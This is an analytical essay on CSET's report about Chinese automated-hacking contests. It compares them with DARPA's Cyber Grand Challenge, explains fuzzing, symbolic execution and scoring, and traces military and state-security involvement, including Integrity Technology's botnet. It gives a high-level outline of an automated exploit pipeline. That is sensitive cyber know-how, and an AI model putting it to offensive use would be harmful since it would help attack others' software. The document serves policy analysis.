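# "Robot Hacking Games": the CSET report on China's automated-hacking competitions

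## The report's argument and the American contest behind it

*Robot Hacking Games*, by Dakota Cary, is a short policy report on Chinese contests in which computer programs find, exploit and repair flaws in other software without human help. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in September 2021. Cary, then a research analyst on CSET's CyberAI project, wrote it for American policymakers and used the closing pages to advise the United States on what to fund. Cary's main claim is that China took up an idea the United States had tried once, in a 2016 contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge, and turned it into a regular series, with the Chinese military increasingly in charge.

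Cary worked almost entirely from public documents. For the Chinese contests, these are mostly Chinese-language announcements from universities, security companies and government offices, read alongside national policy papers on AI and cybersecurity. The one interview, with an unnamed person familiar with the first Chinese contest, supports only an anecdote about that event. The documents are good evidence of who held a contest, who supervised it and who won. They are weaker evidence of how well the machines performed, since a university announcing a prize has little reason to dwell on its system's failures. They also can't show what a ministry or an army did with the results.

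### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Cary treats the discovery, exploitation and patching of software flaws as one "vulnerability lifecycle", and uses the abbreviation AVL tools for software that automates it. A four-line program is enough to show what each job involves:

```
read a message from the network
if the message begins with "SAVE":
    copy the rest of it into a 16-byte slot
reply "done"
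```

The programmer forgot to check the length of the input, so if someone sends "SAVE" followed by 200 letters, the program fills the slot and keeps writing over whatever lies next to it in memory. That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner did not intend. This kind is called a buffer overflow, and *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) lists it among the most commonly exploited. An oversized message will probably just crash the program unless it is carefully written to overwrite the address of the next instruction, which can make the program run the attacker's code. A message written to do this is called an exploit. The patch is one extra line that rejects anything longer than 16 bytes.

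A machine could look for the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of generated messages and recording which ones crash it. Fuzzing is fast and copes with large programs, but it is bad at getting past checks like the one on the second line. Four random bytes spell "SAVE" about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the fuzzer can't reach the faulty copy until they do.

Symbolic execution instead runs the program with unknowns in place of the message's bytes and records what must be true of them at each fork. The program gets past the second line only if the first byte is S, the second is A, and so on. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, then produces "SAVE" at once. But every fork can double the number of routes to follow, so thirty forks in a row can give more than a billion. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes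 the compromise that the team, a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built for the 2016 contest. Their system relies mainly on a fuzzer and uses symbolic execution to produce inputs that reach parts of the program the fuzzer has not.

An attacker and a defender need the same tool to find a message that crashes a program. The attacker then uses that message to learn which parts of memory a message can control, while the defender uses it to find where the check is missing. Cary therefore treats the three jobs together, and a contest in automated defence is unavoidably also a contest in automated attack.

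### Seven machines and a referee

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, set up the Cyber Grand Challenge because repairing software by hand was too slow. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes an "artisanal" process that could take months, while attackers needed only one unrepaired flaw. More than a hundred teams entered. A qualifying round on 131 unfamiliar programs cut the field to seven, whose machines competed on a stage in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. DARPA called each machine a "cyber reasoning system." The machines followed reasoning procedures that their builders had written in advance, and Cary points out in an endnote that none used machine learning.

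The format was an automated version of capture the flag, a hacking game in which teams defend their copies of the same software and steal hidden strings of data, called flags, from other teams' copies. Each team had 64 servers and could not intervene once play began. According to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final ran for 96 rounds over just more than nine hours.

Machines could attack each other only through a referee system, which ran each submitted exploit against the rival's copy of the program. An exploit counted if it crashed the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for seizing control, or read four consecutive bytes from a protected page of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. Machines also submitted their patches through the referee, and each could download its rivals' patched programs to look for remaining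 holes.

DARPA made the setting much simpler than the real world. The programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with only seven system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) notes that Linux has more than 300. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplification was the main reason the contest was possible.

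### What a patch cost

The scoring formula is surprisingly hard to find in DARPA's rules. fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest data, reports that the rulebook only outlines the components and that the formula itself turned up in the event brochure, DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. A guide for contestants, DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, has the same product of three terms, and so do the scoring's designers, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*. With the scale factor of 100 used in the final, each program in each round earned:

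score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked, and worked fast enough, after patching. Security was 2 if no rival's exploit succeeded against the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine successfully exploited, for a maximum of 2. A machine could therefore earn at most 400 points on one program in one round.

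Two rules penalized patching. A machine that replaced a program scored zero for that program in the following round, while rivals inspected the new version. After that, the referee compared the patched program with the original on running time, memory use and file size. Slowdowns of up to 5% carried no penalty, and larger ones reduced the availability score along a curve that DARPA kept from the teams.

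Suppose a machine can exploit three of its six rivals, so its evaluation is 1.5, and a rival can exploit the machine. The availability of 0.8 for the slow patch is illustrative.

| The machine's program that round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, and a rival's exploit succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Out of service while a patch goes in | 0 | – | – | 0 |
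| Patched, exploit blocked, full speed | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Patched, exploit blocked, but slower | 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 240 |

The slowdown lowers the score by 60 points every round. The clean patch earns 150 points a round more than leaving the program alone, so it makes up for its lost round after one round. The slow patch gains only 90 points a round and needs two rounds to break even. If availability fell to 0.5, the patched program would earn 150 points a round, the same as the vulnerable original.

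If no rival had an exploit, the unpatched program was already earning 300 points. The clean patch would then lose 300 points without any gain, and the slow patch would lose 60 points in every round the program stayed in play.

The effect is visible in the real scores. Mayhem, the eventual winner, replaced three of its programs in round 4, according to Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. In fuzyll's round-by-round table, Mayhem's score drops from 2,733 to 2,242 and then recovers to 2,765.

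### Who won, and by doing what

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, took first place and $2 million. DARPA (2016) awarded $1 million for second place and $750,000 for third. Team Shellphish's tally of the final looks like this:

| Machine (team) | Final score | Programs it exploited in rivals' copies | Its own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
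| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The ranking is a poor guide to technical strength. Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and lost flags on the fewest, yet came third because its builders had guessed that rivals would break about 70% of the programs and set it to patch everything. Rivals broke far fewer, and the machine lost around 17,000 points from patching downtime alone. Team Shellphish estimated that it would have won if it had delayed each patch until it had launched its own exploit. Mayhem patched only ten programs. It broke down around the middle of the game and captured its last flag in round 49, but still won comfortably because an unpatched program that nobody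 attacks keeps earning 200 points a round.

Team Shellphish estimated that a machine that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points, and fuzyll put the figure at 258,500. Either score would have taken third place and $750,000. Both estimates assume that teams revealed every exploit that would have worked on an unpatched program, so the true figure might be a bit lower. Fuzyll blames this result more on the difficulty of the problem than on the design of the game, which seems fair. The best machine earned less than half of the 568,800 points possible.

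The machines broke 20 programs, just under a quarter of the total, though accounts differ on what the total was. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives 82 programs in its introduction and 87 vulnerable challenges a page later. The scoring's designers also give 20 of 82, and Team Shellphish count 82 programs in the final, so 82 is better supported. DARPA had planted at least one vulnerability in every program, so seven machines working all day failed to prove a flaw in about three-quarters of the vulnerable programs.

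The record on patching is also mixed. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs but had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Price and colleagues had hoped the penalties would push teams to repair the specific flaw. Teams found instead that DARPA had padded its very small programs with filler data and needless computation. Stripping these out gave them enough room to add general-purpose defences while losing few points, so the machine did not have to work out what was wrong with the program.

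### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacker conference held alongside DARPA's event. It finished last, as Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had expected: "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem scored 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team above it but far short of the winner's 113,555, according to the final table from LegitBS (2016), the group that organised the human contest.

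LegitBS add that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams "many times" during play. Cary writes that it led some of them in the first ten hours and, elsewhere, that it led two of the fourteen. For the figure of two, Cary cites DARPA's announcement of the machine contest's results, which doesn't mention Mayhem leading anyone at DEF CON. An early lead over some human teams is well attested, but the figure of two is not. The detail matters a little because Cary reports that Xu Guibao, a Chinese policy adviser, compared the lead to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a Go champion earlier that year.

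Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues argued that the machines did worse than people because they could not identify what a program was for. A person who sees a text-based game will try to play it, which leads to parts of the code that mutated inputs seldom reach. When the researchers let people with no security training suggest inputs to a modified Mechanical Phish, it found 56 bugs in a set of 85 programs, up from 36.

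Cary describes the contest's software as relatively simple and says that five years after the contest, companies still used the technology piecemeal, mostly to find flaws, because nobody trusted it to patch software on its own. ForAllSecure did win a contract to deploy its system for the Defense Department.

### The argument in seven steps

From here Cary builds a case about China. Its steps do not all have the same kind of support.

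1. The Cyber Grand Challenge proved that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws unaided. This is documented, for small programs on a simplified operating system.

2. DARPA did not repeat the contest, and divided the research among separate programmes. This is documented too. Cary's further point, that the field lost its focal point and some of its public incentive as a result, is an inference.

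3. China held at least seven finals of its own from 2017, or at least a dozen events if preliminary rounds count. This is documented, from the announcements of organisers and contestants.

4. Chinese policy turned the work into a political duty. This is inferred. The policy papers exist and call for better technology of this general kind, but the "de facto political mandate" is Cary's reading of how universities and companies would respond to them.

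5. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) moved in, first supervising a contest in 2019 and then running one through a laboratory in 2021. The names of the supervising bodies are documented. Cary inferred which military department the laboratory belongs to, partly from the affiliations on a research paper, and also inferred what the army wanted from the contests.

6. China's state hackers will benefit. This is inferred, and it is the step on which the warning depends. Cary's evidence is a precedent: *MIT Technology Review* had reported that the Chinese government took a prize-winning iPhone exploit from a different hacking contest and used it to spy on Uyghurs. Cary judges that the robot games are "likely no different", but cites no case of a tool passing from one of them to a state hacking team.

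7. The United States should consider whether it is investing enough, and could begin with public contests whose prizes are large enough to turn winners into businesses. This is a recommendation, and a hedged one. It needs the first two steps more than the sixth, since a country might want better tools for repairing its own software whatever the Chinese military was doing.

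## How the Robot Hacking Games were played and how well the machines did

The first Chinese game took place in Wuhan in September 2017, thirteen months after the American final. Cary describes it as an attempt to recreate the Cyber Grand Challenge, down to the coloured trim and team logos on the server racks, although the scoring and structure differed. It was called the International Robot Hacking Game, but only three of the twenty-two teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and later games dropped the international element. Halfbit, a team from the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA academy, won. A Zhejiang University team called phrack won a third prize.

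Cary adds that the winner beat a finalist from the American contest, which would help show how good the Chinese machines were, but the evidence is thin. The American team in Wuhan was called Highlander and came from the University of California, Riverside. No team in the Cyber Grand Challenge had used that name. Cary links Highlander to the American contest through the CV of Chengyu Song, a Riverside faculty member who had taken part in the contest and "likely led" Highlander, but concedes in the same endnote that "there is no sourcing that directly supports this claim." Cary also describes Song as a participant, and most teams in the American contest never reached the final. Even a finalist might have brought a different machine to Wuhan.

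One Chinese team apparently copied code that an American entrant had published, but it didn't win. This account comes from Cary's single anonymous interview, but it is plausible because at least one other, more serious Chinese team also built on an American machine.

### One game, stage by stage

A pseudonymous contestant, 0xaww, in *RHG & AutoPwn Robot*, explained in 2021 how to build an entrant. Each team connects its own computer to a powerful server, which connects in turn to the organisers' platform. Before play begins, the organisers cut these links in stages. They then restore the link between the server and the platform but leave the team's computer disconnected, so nobody can help the robot from that point on. The robot works through four stages:

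1. It asks the platform for the list of challenges. Each entry gives the address of a target machine running a flawed program, the location of the flag on that machine, and a link to a copy of the program.

2. It downloads the copy and fuzzes it. 0xaww used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free and widely used fuzzer. The organisers supply the programs already compiled and without the markers AFL normally uses to follow a program's progress, so the robot has to run them inside an emulator.

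3. It tries to turn a crash into a working exploit and sends the exploit to the target machine. 0xaww mainly used Zeratool for this, a free tool that relies on AFL and on the symbolic execution software angr.

4. If the attack succeeds, the robot reads the flag and submits it for points.

Throughout the game the robot also sends the platform a regular "heartbeat" message to show that it is still running.

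AutoPwn, a contest on Baidu's platform, set an easier task. The robot sent an input to the platform, which checked whether the input crashed the program. There was no target machine to attack. Some AutoPwn challenges also required the input to take control of the program, but 0xaww reports that the first AutoPwn contest of 2021 had only challenges that required a crash. In the earlier example of a program that copies a message into a 16-byte slot, any long enough "SAVE" message would have scored. In a robot game, the robot would also have had to craft that message into something that could retrieve the flag. A good AutoPwn result is therefore evidence of good fuzzing, but only weak evidence that a machine could break into anything.

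Rounds also differed in length, lasting about an hour in the robot games and ten minutes in AutoPwn. Every AutoPwn submission had to include the current round number, so a robot that fuzzed for half an hour and then submitted its crash under the old number got nothing. But the organisers changed the programs only about every two hours, so a robot that restarted its fuzzer each round lost much of its work. 0xaww instead ran the fuzzer in the background for two hours while a separate process checked for new crashes and submitted them.

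Much of the advice is about avoiding breakdowns. In 0xaww's first design, the robot finished each stage for every program before starting the next, so one failed download could prevent it from fuzzing anything. The second design gave each program its own process. Bad timing could also cause failures. If a robot fetched a link a second before a round ended and used it a second after, it would download an empty file. 0xaww thought that fuzzing and exploitation determined how high a robot scored, but that error handling determined whether it scored at all. Mayhem broke down halfway through the American final and still won, but a robot that only attacks earns nothing while it is out of action.

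According to the notes, a robot could try a large library of scripts written for earlier challenges instead of working out an exploit. 0xaww calls this a bit absurd, since the team with the biggest library wins, but says it often worked remarkably well because countless contests reused old challenges. This is one contestant's opinion, and 0xaww doesn't say which contests did so. If the robot games were among them, robots won some of the flags by recognising old problems, which is a different skill from finding flaws in unfamiliar software. DARPA had guarded against this by commissioning new programs.

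### AutoDES, a machine that finished fifth and seventh

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a much more technical account of their own entrant, AutoDES, in *Automated Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation in the Internet of Things*. AutoDES finished seventh in a 2018 robot game in Wuhan and fifth in a 2019 game in Beijing. Despite its title, most of the paper is about the ordinary compiled programs from those two contests.

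AutoDES follows the architecture of Mechanical Phish and keeps some of its component names. When it receives a program, it first tries a quick method that works on simple overflows. If that fails, it runs five tools that look for crashes, then tries three exploit generators on each crash until one opens a shell (a command line on the target machine).

Driller, the tool that combined fuzzing and symbolic execution in Mechanical Phish, starts with the fuzzer. Wang and colleagues reversed the order in a tool called Anti-Driller. It picks a path through the program, uses symbolic execution to produce an input that follows it, and gives that input to the fuzzer as a starting point. In one-hour runs on the nine programs that AutoDES could exploit, Anti-Driller was the only tool to find crashes in two, both of which had a check that the fuzzers could not get past. It found no crashes in the other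 seven, where all four older tools did, so it was useful as an addition to them but would have been a poor replacement.

Rex, the exploit generator from Mechanical Phish, also transferred poorly from the American contest to ordinary software, working on three of the nine programs. The two main generators that Wang and colleagues added worked on eight each. Rex had been built for DARPA's simplified operating system, so a Chinese team that merely copied it would have struggled.

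AutoDES also had to divide its computing power among the tools, and here the reported improvement is less convincing. Wang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate schedules, keeps the better ones, and combines and randomly alters them to make new candidates. A schedule's fitness is

fitness = 1 ÷ (sum of the expected running times of all tasks)

This formula ignores the time tasks spend waiting. The paper's worked example has five tasks, of sizes 3,000, 400, 1,200, 8,000 and 20,000, and three computers with speeds of 400, 1,000 and 2,500. Its final schedule gives the first three tasks to the middle computer and the last two to the fastest, for a total running time of 15.8. Giving all five tasks to the fastest computer lowers the total to 13.04, so that schedule scores better under the formula. But if each computer runs its tasks one after another, the paper's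 schedule finishes after 11.2 units of time, while the other takes 13.04 and leaves two computers idle. The experiments did show less running time per task than under round-robin scheduling, which assigns tasks to computers in turn. They didn't include Mechanical Phish's own scheduler, which the paper dismisses as inefficient.

Wang and colleagues sorted the contest programs by type of flaw and reported which ones AutoDES could exploit:

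| Type of flaw | 2018 programs | Exploited | 2019 programs | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | 13 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Format string | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Heap overflow | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Protocol flaw | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Logical flaw | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 6 | 20 | 3 |

The clearest pattern is that AutoDES exploited none of the 17 heap overflows in the two contests. The stack holds a function's temporary data close to the address of the code that should run next, so an overflow there can often overwrite that address directly. The heap holds memory that a program requests as it runs, and an attacker usually has to work out how separate pieces of it are arranged before an overflow is useful. AutoDES also failed on the one logical flaw. Such a flaw makes a program do the wrong thing without necessarily crashing, so a fuzzer has little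 to detect.

AutoDES came fifth in a contest where it could exploit only three of the 20 programs, which doesn't suggest a strong field. But the paper reports the placings and the exploit counts separately, and never says that AutoDES exploited those programs during the contests. The counts may come from later runs on the researchers' own computers.

The Chinese and American results can't be compared directly. AutoDES exploited 24% of the programs in 2018 and 15% in 2019, while Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of 82, or 18%, in the American final. Mechanical Phish attacked copies that rivals might have patched, whereas a robot in the format that 0xaww describes attacked the organisers' unpatched copies. But Mechanical Phish worked on DARPA's simplified system and only had to give the referee a token proof, while AutoDES had to open a shell on an ordinary system. The time limits also differed,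 and nobody has matched the two sets of programs for difficulty. The figures do show that AutoDES could not break most of the programs it was given, two and three years after the American final.

### Did the games test patching?

Cary writes that the first Chinese game, like the American contest, tested the ability to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities. Entrants who described later games mentioned only finding and exploiting them.

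Wang and colleagues removed patching from the Mechanical Phish design, and they count the data it needed as part of the "unnecessary" storage they cut, about 70% of the total. This alone is weak evidence that the games involved no patching, since a team can leave patching out because it is hard, and the American final had shown that a machine could rank well without patching anything. 0xaww's notes are stronger evidence. They list everything that passes between a robot and the platform (heartbeats, challenge details, downloads and answers), and the list includes no way to upload a repaired program. A robot would also have no reason to upload one, because the target machines belong to the organisers and it has nothing of its own to defend.

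None of this settles whether a patch could earn points in 2017. The rules would show that, but Cary's account of that game relies on an article published on September 22, 2017. The first game may have included patching, and the organisers may have dropped it later. It seems safe to conclude that by 2021 at least one standard version of the robot game tested only attack.

This weakens Cary's claim that China was running its own Cyber Grand Challenge year after year, since the hardest part of DARPA's game was repairing a program without breaking it or slowing it down. But it also makes the games look more useful to an attacker than to a defender, which fits Cary's warning. A defender could still use the tools to find flaws and fix them by hand.

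### Did the machines use machine learning?

Bruce Schneier (2022), a writer on computer security, discussed the Chinese contests in an essay also called *Robot Hacking Games*. He wrote of modern machine learning techniques, "Certainly most of the Robot Hacking Games entrants are using ..." He offered this as an inference and gave no example of an entrant using them. He also wrote that few details of the games were available and that he had learned of them from Cary's report.

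That report contains the opposite claim. In the endnote where Cary says the American machines did not use machine learning, he says the same of the Chinese machines, and he cites no source for this either.

Entrants' descriptions of their own machines support Cary. 0xaww describes a fuzzer, an exploit generator and a library of scripts. AutoDES combined fuzzing, symbolic execution and a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good schedule but does not train a model on data. *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes work on machine learning as "pioneer studies", lists its drawbacks as slowness and high cost, and argues that future machines will depend on it. Zhongru Wang, who co-wrote the survey, was also the lead author of the AutoDES paper, so a researcher who helped build a 2018 entrant saw machine learning mainly as the next step.

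Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as machine learning. Ji and colleagues cite AFLFast and AFLGo, two improved versions of AFL, as signs of a trend towards machine learning in software security. AFLFast uses a probability model called a Markov chain to decide which inputs to spend more effort on, and AFLGo uses simulated annealing, a search method that becomes more selective over time. AutoDES ran both, so someone using the term that loosely could say it used machine learning, but Schneier's phrase "modern machine learning techniques" suggests something more like a trained neural network.

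Two entrants are too small a sample of the teams that played to support Cary's unqualified "none". But there is even less evidence for Schneier's "certainly", and Cary's account is more reliable for the years up to 2021.

### Teams of people and machines

The 2021 Zongheng Cup changed the format by including human players again. Cary describes three-on-three, capture-the-flag-style matches in which each side had two people and an automated system that supported them. He cites an announcement by the security company Qi An Xin that a team called IQ won the cup's robot contest.

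The change made technical sense, since Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues had shown that even untrained people could help a machine find more flaws. DARPA was pursuing the same combination in a research programme called Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), and Cary takes the cup as a sign that Chinese and American ideas about using these tools were converging. The formats do look alike, but we can't tell how much the machines contributed from a winning score for two skilled hackers and a robot without knowing what the hackers would have scored alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had run their system both with and without human help, but Cary reports no such comparison for the Zongheng Cup.

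## Who ran the games, and whether state hackers gained from them

Cary attributes the spread of the robot games mainly to politics. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that China should become a "cyber powerhouse", a phrase Cary calls intentionally vague. Officials spent the next few years writing strategy papers on what it meant in practice. DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge around the same time, and Chinese policy journals and trade magazines followed it closely.

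### A slogan, an article and two plans

Cary connects the slogan to the machines through Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the lead author of a 2015 government plan for AI. According to Cary, three events shaped Xu's thinking: AlphaGo's victory in early 2016, Mayhem's short-lived lead over human teams that August, and WannaCry, ransomware that spread through networks around the world, including China's, in spring 2017. In a 2017 article on what China could learn from the United States, Xu urged China to speed up work on "a networked system of autonomous repair and offensive and defensive robots", meaning machines like the ones in DARPA's final.

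Nothing else in the policy record is that specific. The government's main AI plan, also from 2017, has only a general line about the need to "strengthen AI cybersecurity technology research and development". Cary writes that the Communist Party "channeled" Xu's recommendations into it. But the article and the plan came out at about the same time, and the line is so broad that almost anyone could have suggested it. The plan for 2018 to 2020 is more specific. It calls on companies to apply AI to five security problems: vulnerability discovery, security testing, threat warning, attack detection and emergency response. Exploitation isn't on the list, and neither is patching, unless emergency response includes it. A company could follow the plan without entering a robot hacking game, for example by building a better intrusion detector.

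Both plans are also about AI, and Cary doesn't think the robots qualified as AI. Officials probably counted them as AI anyway. Xu compared Mayhem to AlphaGo, and the organisers of the first game said they wanted to train people in "AI-based cybersecurity". But if the plans' wording covers machines without AI, it could cover nearly anything.

Cary has somewhat better evidence in a 2019 article from *Civil-Military Integration in Cyberspace*, which promoted the robot game as a standard contest format alongside capture the flag. He also cites the head of the security company Qihoo 360, who called automated vulnerability discovery an "Assassin's Mace", a weapon that gives a weaker power an edge over a stronger one. Qihoo 360 ran a national centre for military-civil fusion, China's policy of having civilian research and industry serve the military and vice versa, so its chief presumably knew what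 officials wanted to hear. He may also have had a commercial motive, since his company sells security products.

These papers probably helped universities justify the work. Cary goes further and says that refusing would have been too politically risky for organisations able to develop the technology, but he names none that got into trouble for not taking part.

### Why the prizes were small

Cary also cites the prize money as evidence of the mandate. Winners of robot games got about $50,000, compared with $250,000 at private-sector contests, and he points out that $50,000 wouldn't cover the cost of one researcher in the United States. Chinese teams came anyway, so he concludes that they did so for political reasons.

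An endnote contains a simpler explanation for the size of the prizes. In 2018 China's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued a notice on hacking contests. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024), a survey of 129 Chinese contests for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the two agencies banned "the use of high-value prizes to attract participants", criticised "profit-seeking" players and repeated that hackers needed to apply to the police before competing abroad. They also encouraged ministries to promote contests at home.

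The notice explains why the prizes stayed small but not why teams entered, so Cary's argument could still hold. But small prizes are normal in China, which weakens the argument. Most of the contests that Cary and Benincasa studied paid the winners about $7,000 to $14,000, so $50,000 was generous for such a contest. The Ministry of Public Security's Wangding Cup still attracts tens of thousands of people a year. Universities also have ordinary reasons to take part. In a 2023 Chinese white paper on security training, 63% of the institutions surveyed found contests effective for teaching, and 75% of colleges gave money to students who did well in them. Entering a robot game could also be cheap, since AutoDES and 0xaww's robot both relied heavily on free tools.

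Organisers didn't always obey the ban. The Tianfu Cup, where hackers attack real products such as phones and operating systems, offered $1.4 million in prizes in 2023. The notice also came about nine months after the first robot game, so it can't explain the prize there.

In 2018 the two agencies also required contestants to disclose vulnerabilities to "public security and other relevant departments", which matters more for the question of who benefits. In 2021 the government extended compulsory reporting to industry. At a contest like the Tianfu Cup, the authorities could therefore learn of flaws that the manufacturer didn't yet know about. They would normally learn much less from a robot game, because Chinese capture-the-flag contests typically use known flaws. Cary and Benincasa's account of the notice mentions no requirement for teams to hand over the machines that found the flaws.

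### From the intelligence ministry to the army

Cary's strongest evidence of state interest is the list of bodies that supervised the games.

| Contest | Supervising bodies |
|---|---|
| First robot game, 2017 | 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), Ministry of Education, Central Cyberspace Administration |
| Next two games, to late 2018 | MSS 13th Bureau, Ministry of Education |
| Third Qiangwang Cup, 2019 | Central Cyberspace Administration, PLA Information Engineering University |
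| Zongheng Cup, 2021 | Key State Laboratory for Information System Security Technology |

The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence service. Its 13th Bureau handles general cybersecurity in government agencies, but some of the bureau's regional offices also run hacking operations. Cary could not tell which role explained the bureau's interest in the games, and thought the Ministry of Education's involvement might point to a benign motive.

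Cary and Benincasa's later findings make the education ministry's involvement less reassuring. The same two bodies set up another contest in 2016, the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, and sent ninety students from its first edition to a closed three-month training camp. Under the 2024 rules, semi-finalists were to be added to a national database of cybersecurity talent. Cary and Benincasa think the MSS probably uses the triathlon to spot recruits. But the camp's committee recommended students to members of a trade association, and there are so few public traces of the database that Cary and Benincasa acknowledge it may never have started operating.

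Cary dates the PLA's involvement in the games to the 2019 Qiangwang Cup. The PLA Information Engineering University belonged to the Network Systems Department of the Strategic Support Force, the part of the PLA responsible for military hacking. Cary suggested that the university wanted to recruit students who knew the technology. When Cary and Benincasa examined the cup again in 2024, they found no formal recruitment programme, though they doubted that the military would pass up the chance to recruit. They also listed an "artificial intelligence challenge" at the 2019 cup separately from the main contest, so the robot contest was apparently a side event.

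China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024 and turned its hacking arm into a new Cyberspace Force, directly under the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. In October 2024 Cary and Benincasa still named the university as a co-host of the Qiangwang Cup, so the reorganisation doesn't seem to have ended the university's part in contests.

The laboratory behind the 2021 Zongheng Cup is harder to place, because it publishes little about itself. Cary identified its parent in four steps:

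1. Three authors of a 2015 paper on cyber attack and defence listed the laboratory as their affiliation. All three also listed the Beijing Institute of System Engineering.

2. Either all three held two jobs, or the laboratory was part of the institute.

3. A media organisation owned by Shanghai's city government placed the institute under the PLA's General Armament Department as of 2016.

4. When the PLA reorganised, that department became the Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development for the whole military.

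The link to the PLA looks fairly firm, since three people are unlikely to share the same pair of affiliations by coincidence. The link to this particular department is weaker. Cary says in the endnote that it would fail if the reorganisation had split off pieces of the old department. The PLA did split off some pieces, including the satellite launch sites, which went to the Strategic Support Force. The institute could have moved too, and the evidence for its place in the PLA is five years older than the contest. Cary leaves this caveat out of the main text, which says that the department administers the laboratory. The department survived the 2024 changes, which broke up a different part of the military.

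Cary's account of a growing military role therefore depends on two contests. Cary and Benincasa later found a robot game in the police ministry's Wangding Cup, which complicates that account. Several security agencies seem to have wanted their own robot game, which is somewhat different from the army taking over.

### The company that hosted every game

Integrity Technology Group hosted the games under all the supervisors that Cary lists. He mentions the company only in an endnote, where he writes that it had hosted every Chinese robot contest and owned the format as its intellectual property. Cai Jingjing, a famous Chinese hacker, founded the Beijing company in 2010, according to Greig (2026) in *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon*. Integrity is best known in China for its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking contests and exercises.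 Cary and Benincasa found that it ran the ranges for at least 26 of the 52 recurring capture-the-flag contests they identified, including the Qiangwang and Wangding Cups. They also list it as a second-tier supplier of vulnerabilities to the MSS.

In September 2024 the FBI took over a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that hackers use to disguise where their traffic comes from. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* names Integrity as the company that built and controlled it. The botnet included more than 200,000 home routers, cameras and other consumer devices according to the announcement, and more than 260,000 devices in June 2024 according to a joint advisory that Cary and Benincasa cite. Integrity's customers could log in to a web application to control infected devices and choose attacks through a tool called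 "vulnerability-arsenal". The FBI also held the company responsible for break-ins by Flax Typhoon, the security industry's name for a Chinese hacking group that has concentrated on Taiwan.

Governments have acted against Integrity several times since:

- In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group* describes Flax Typhoon regularly exchanging data with Integrity's infrastructure between summer 2022 and autumn 2023.

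- Britain followed in December 2025. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) lists British public-sector systems among the targets.

- The European Union added its own sanctions in March 2026, over hacks of more than 65,000 devices in six member states, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

- In October 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized web domains behind two of Integrity's hacking tools. Starks (2026), in *DOJ, FBI seize Flax Typhoon-linked hacking tools Microscan, FishHub*, lists a South Carolina power company and airports in Japan and Poland among the targets.

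Integrity told the Shanghai stock exchange in January 2025 that the American sanctions had no factual basis. Chinese officials had already accused the United States and its allies of having "jumped to an unwarranted conclusion" about the botnet, according to ARY News' *US issues cybersecurity sanctions against China's Integrity Technology* (2025). Beijing later dismissed the British sanctions as "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025), and called the European ones unlawful.

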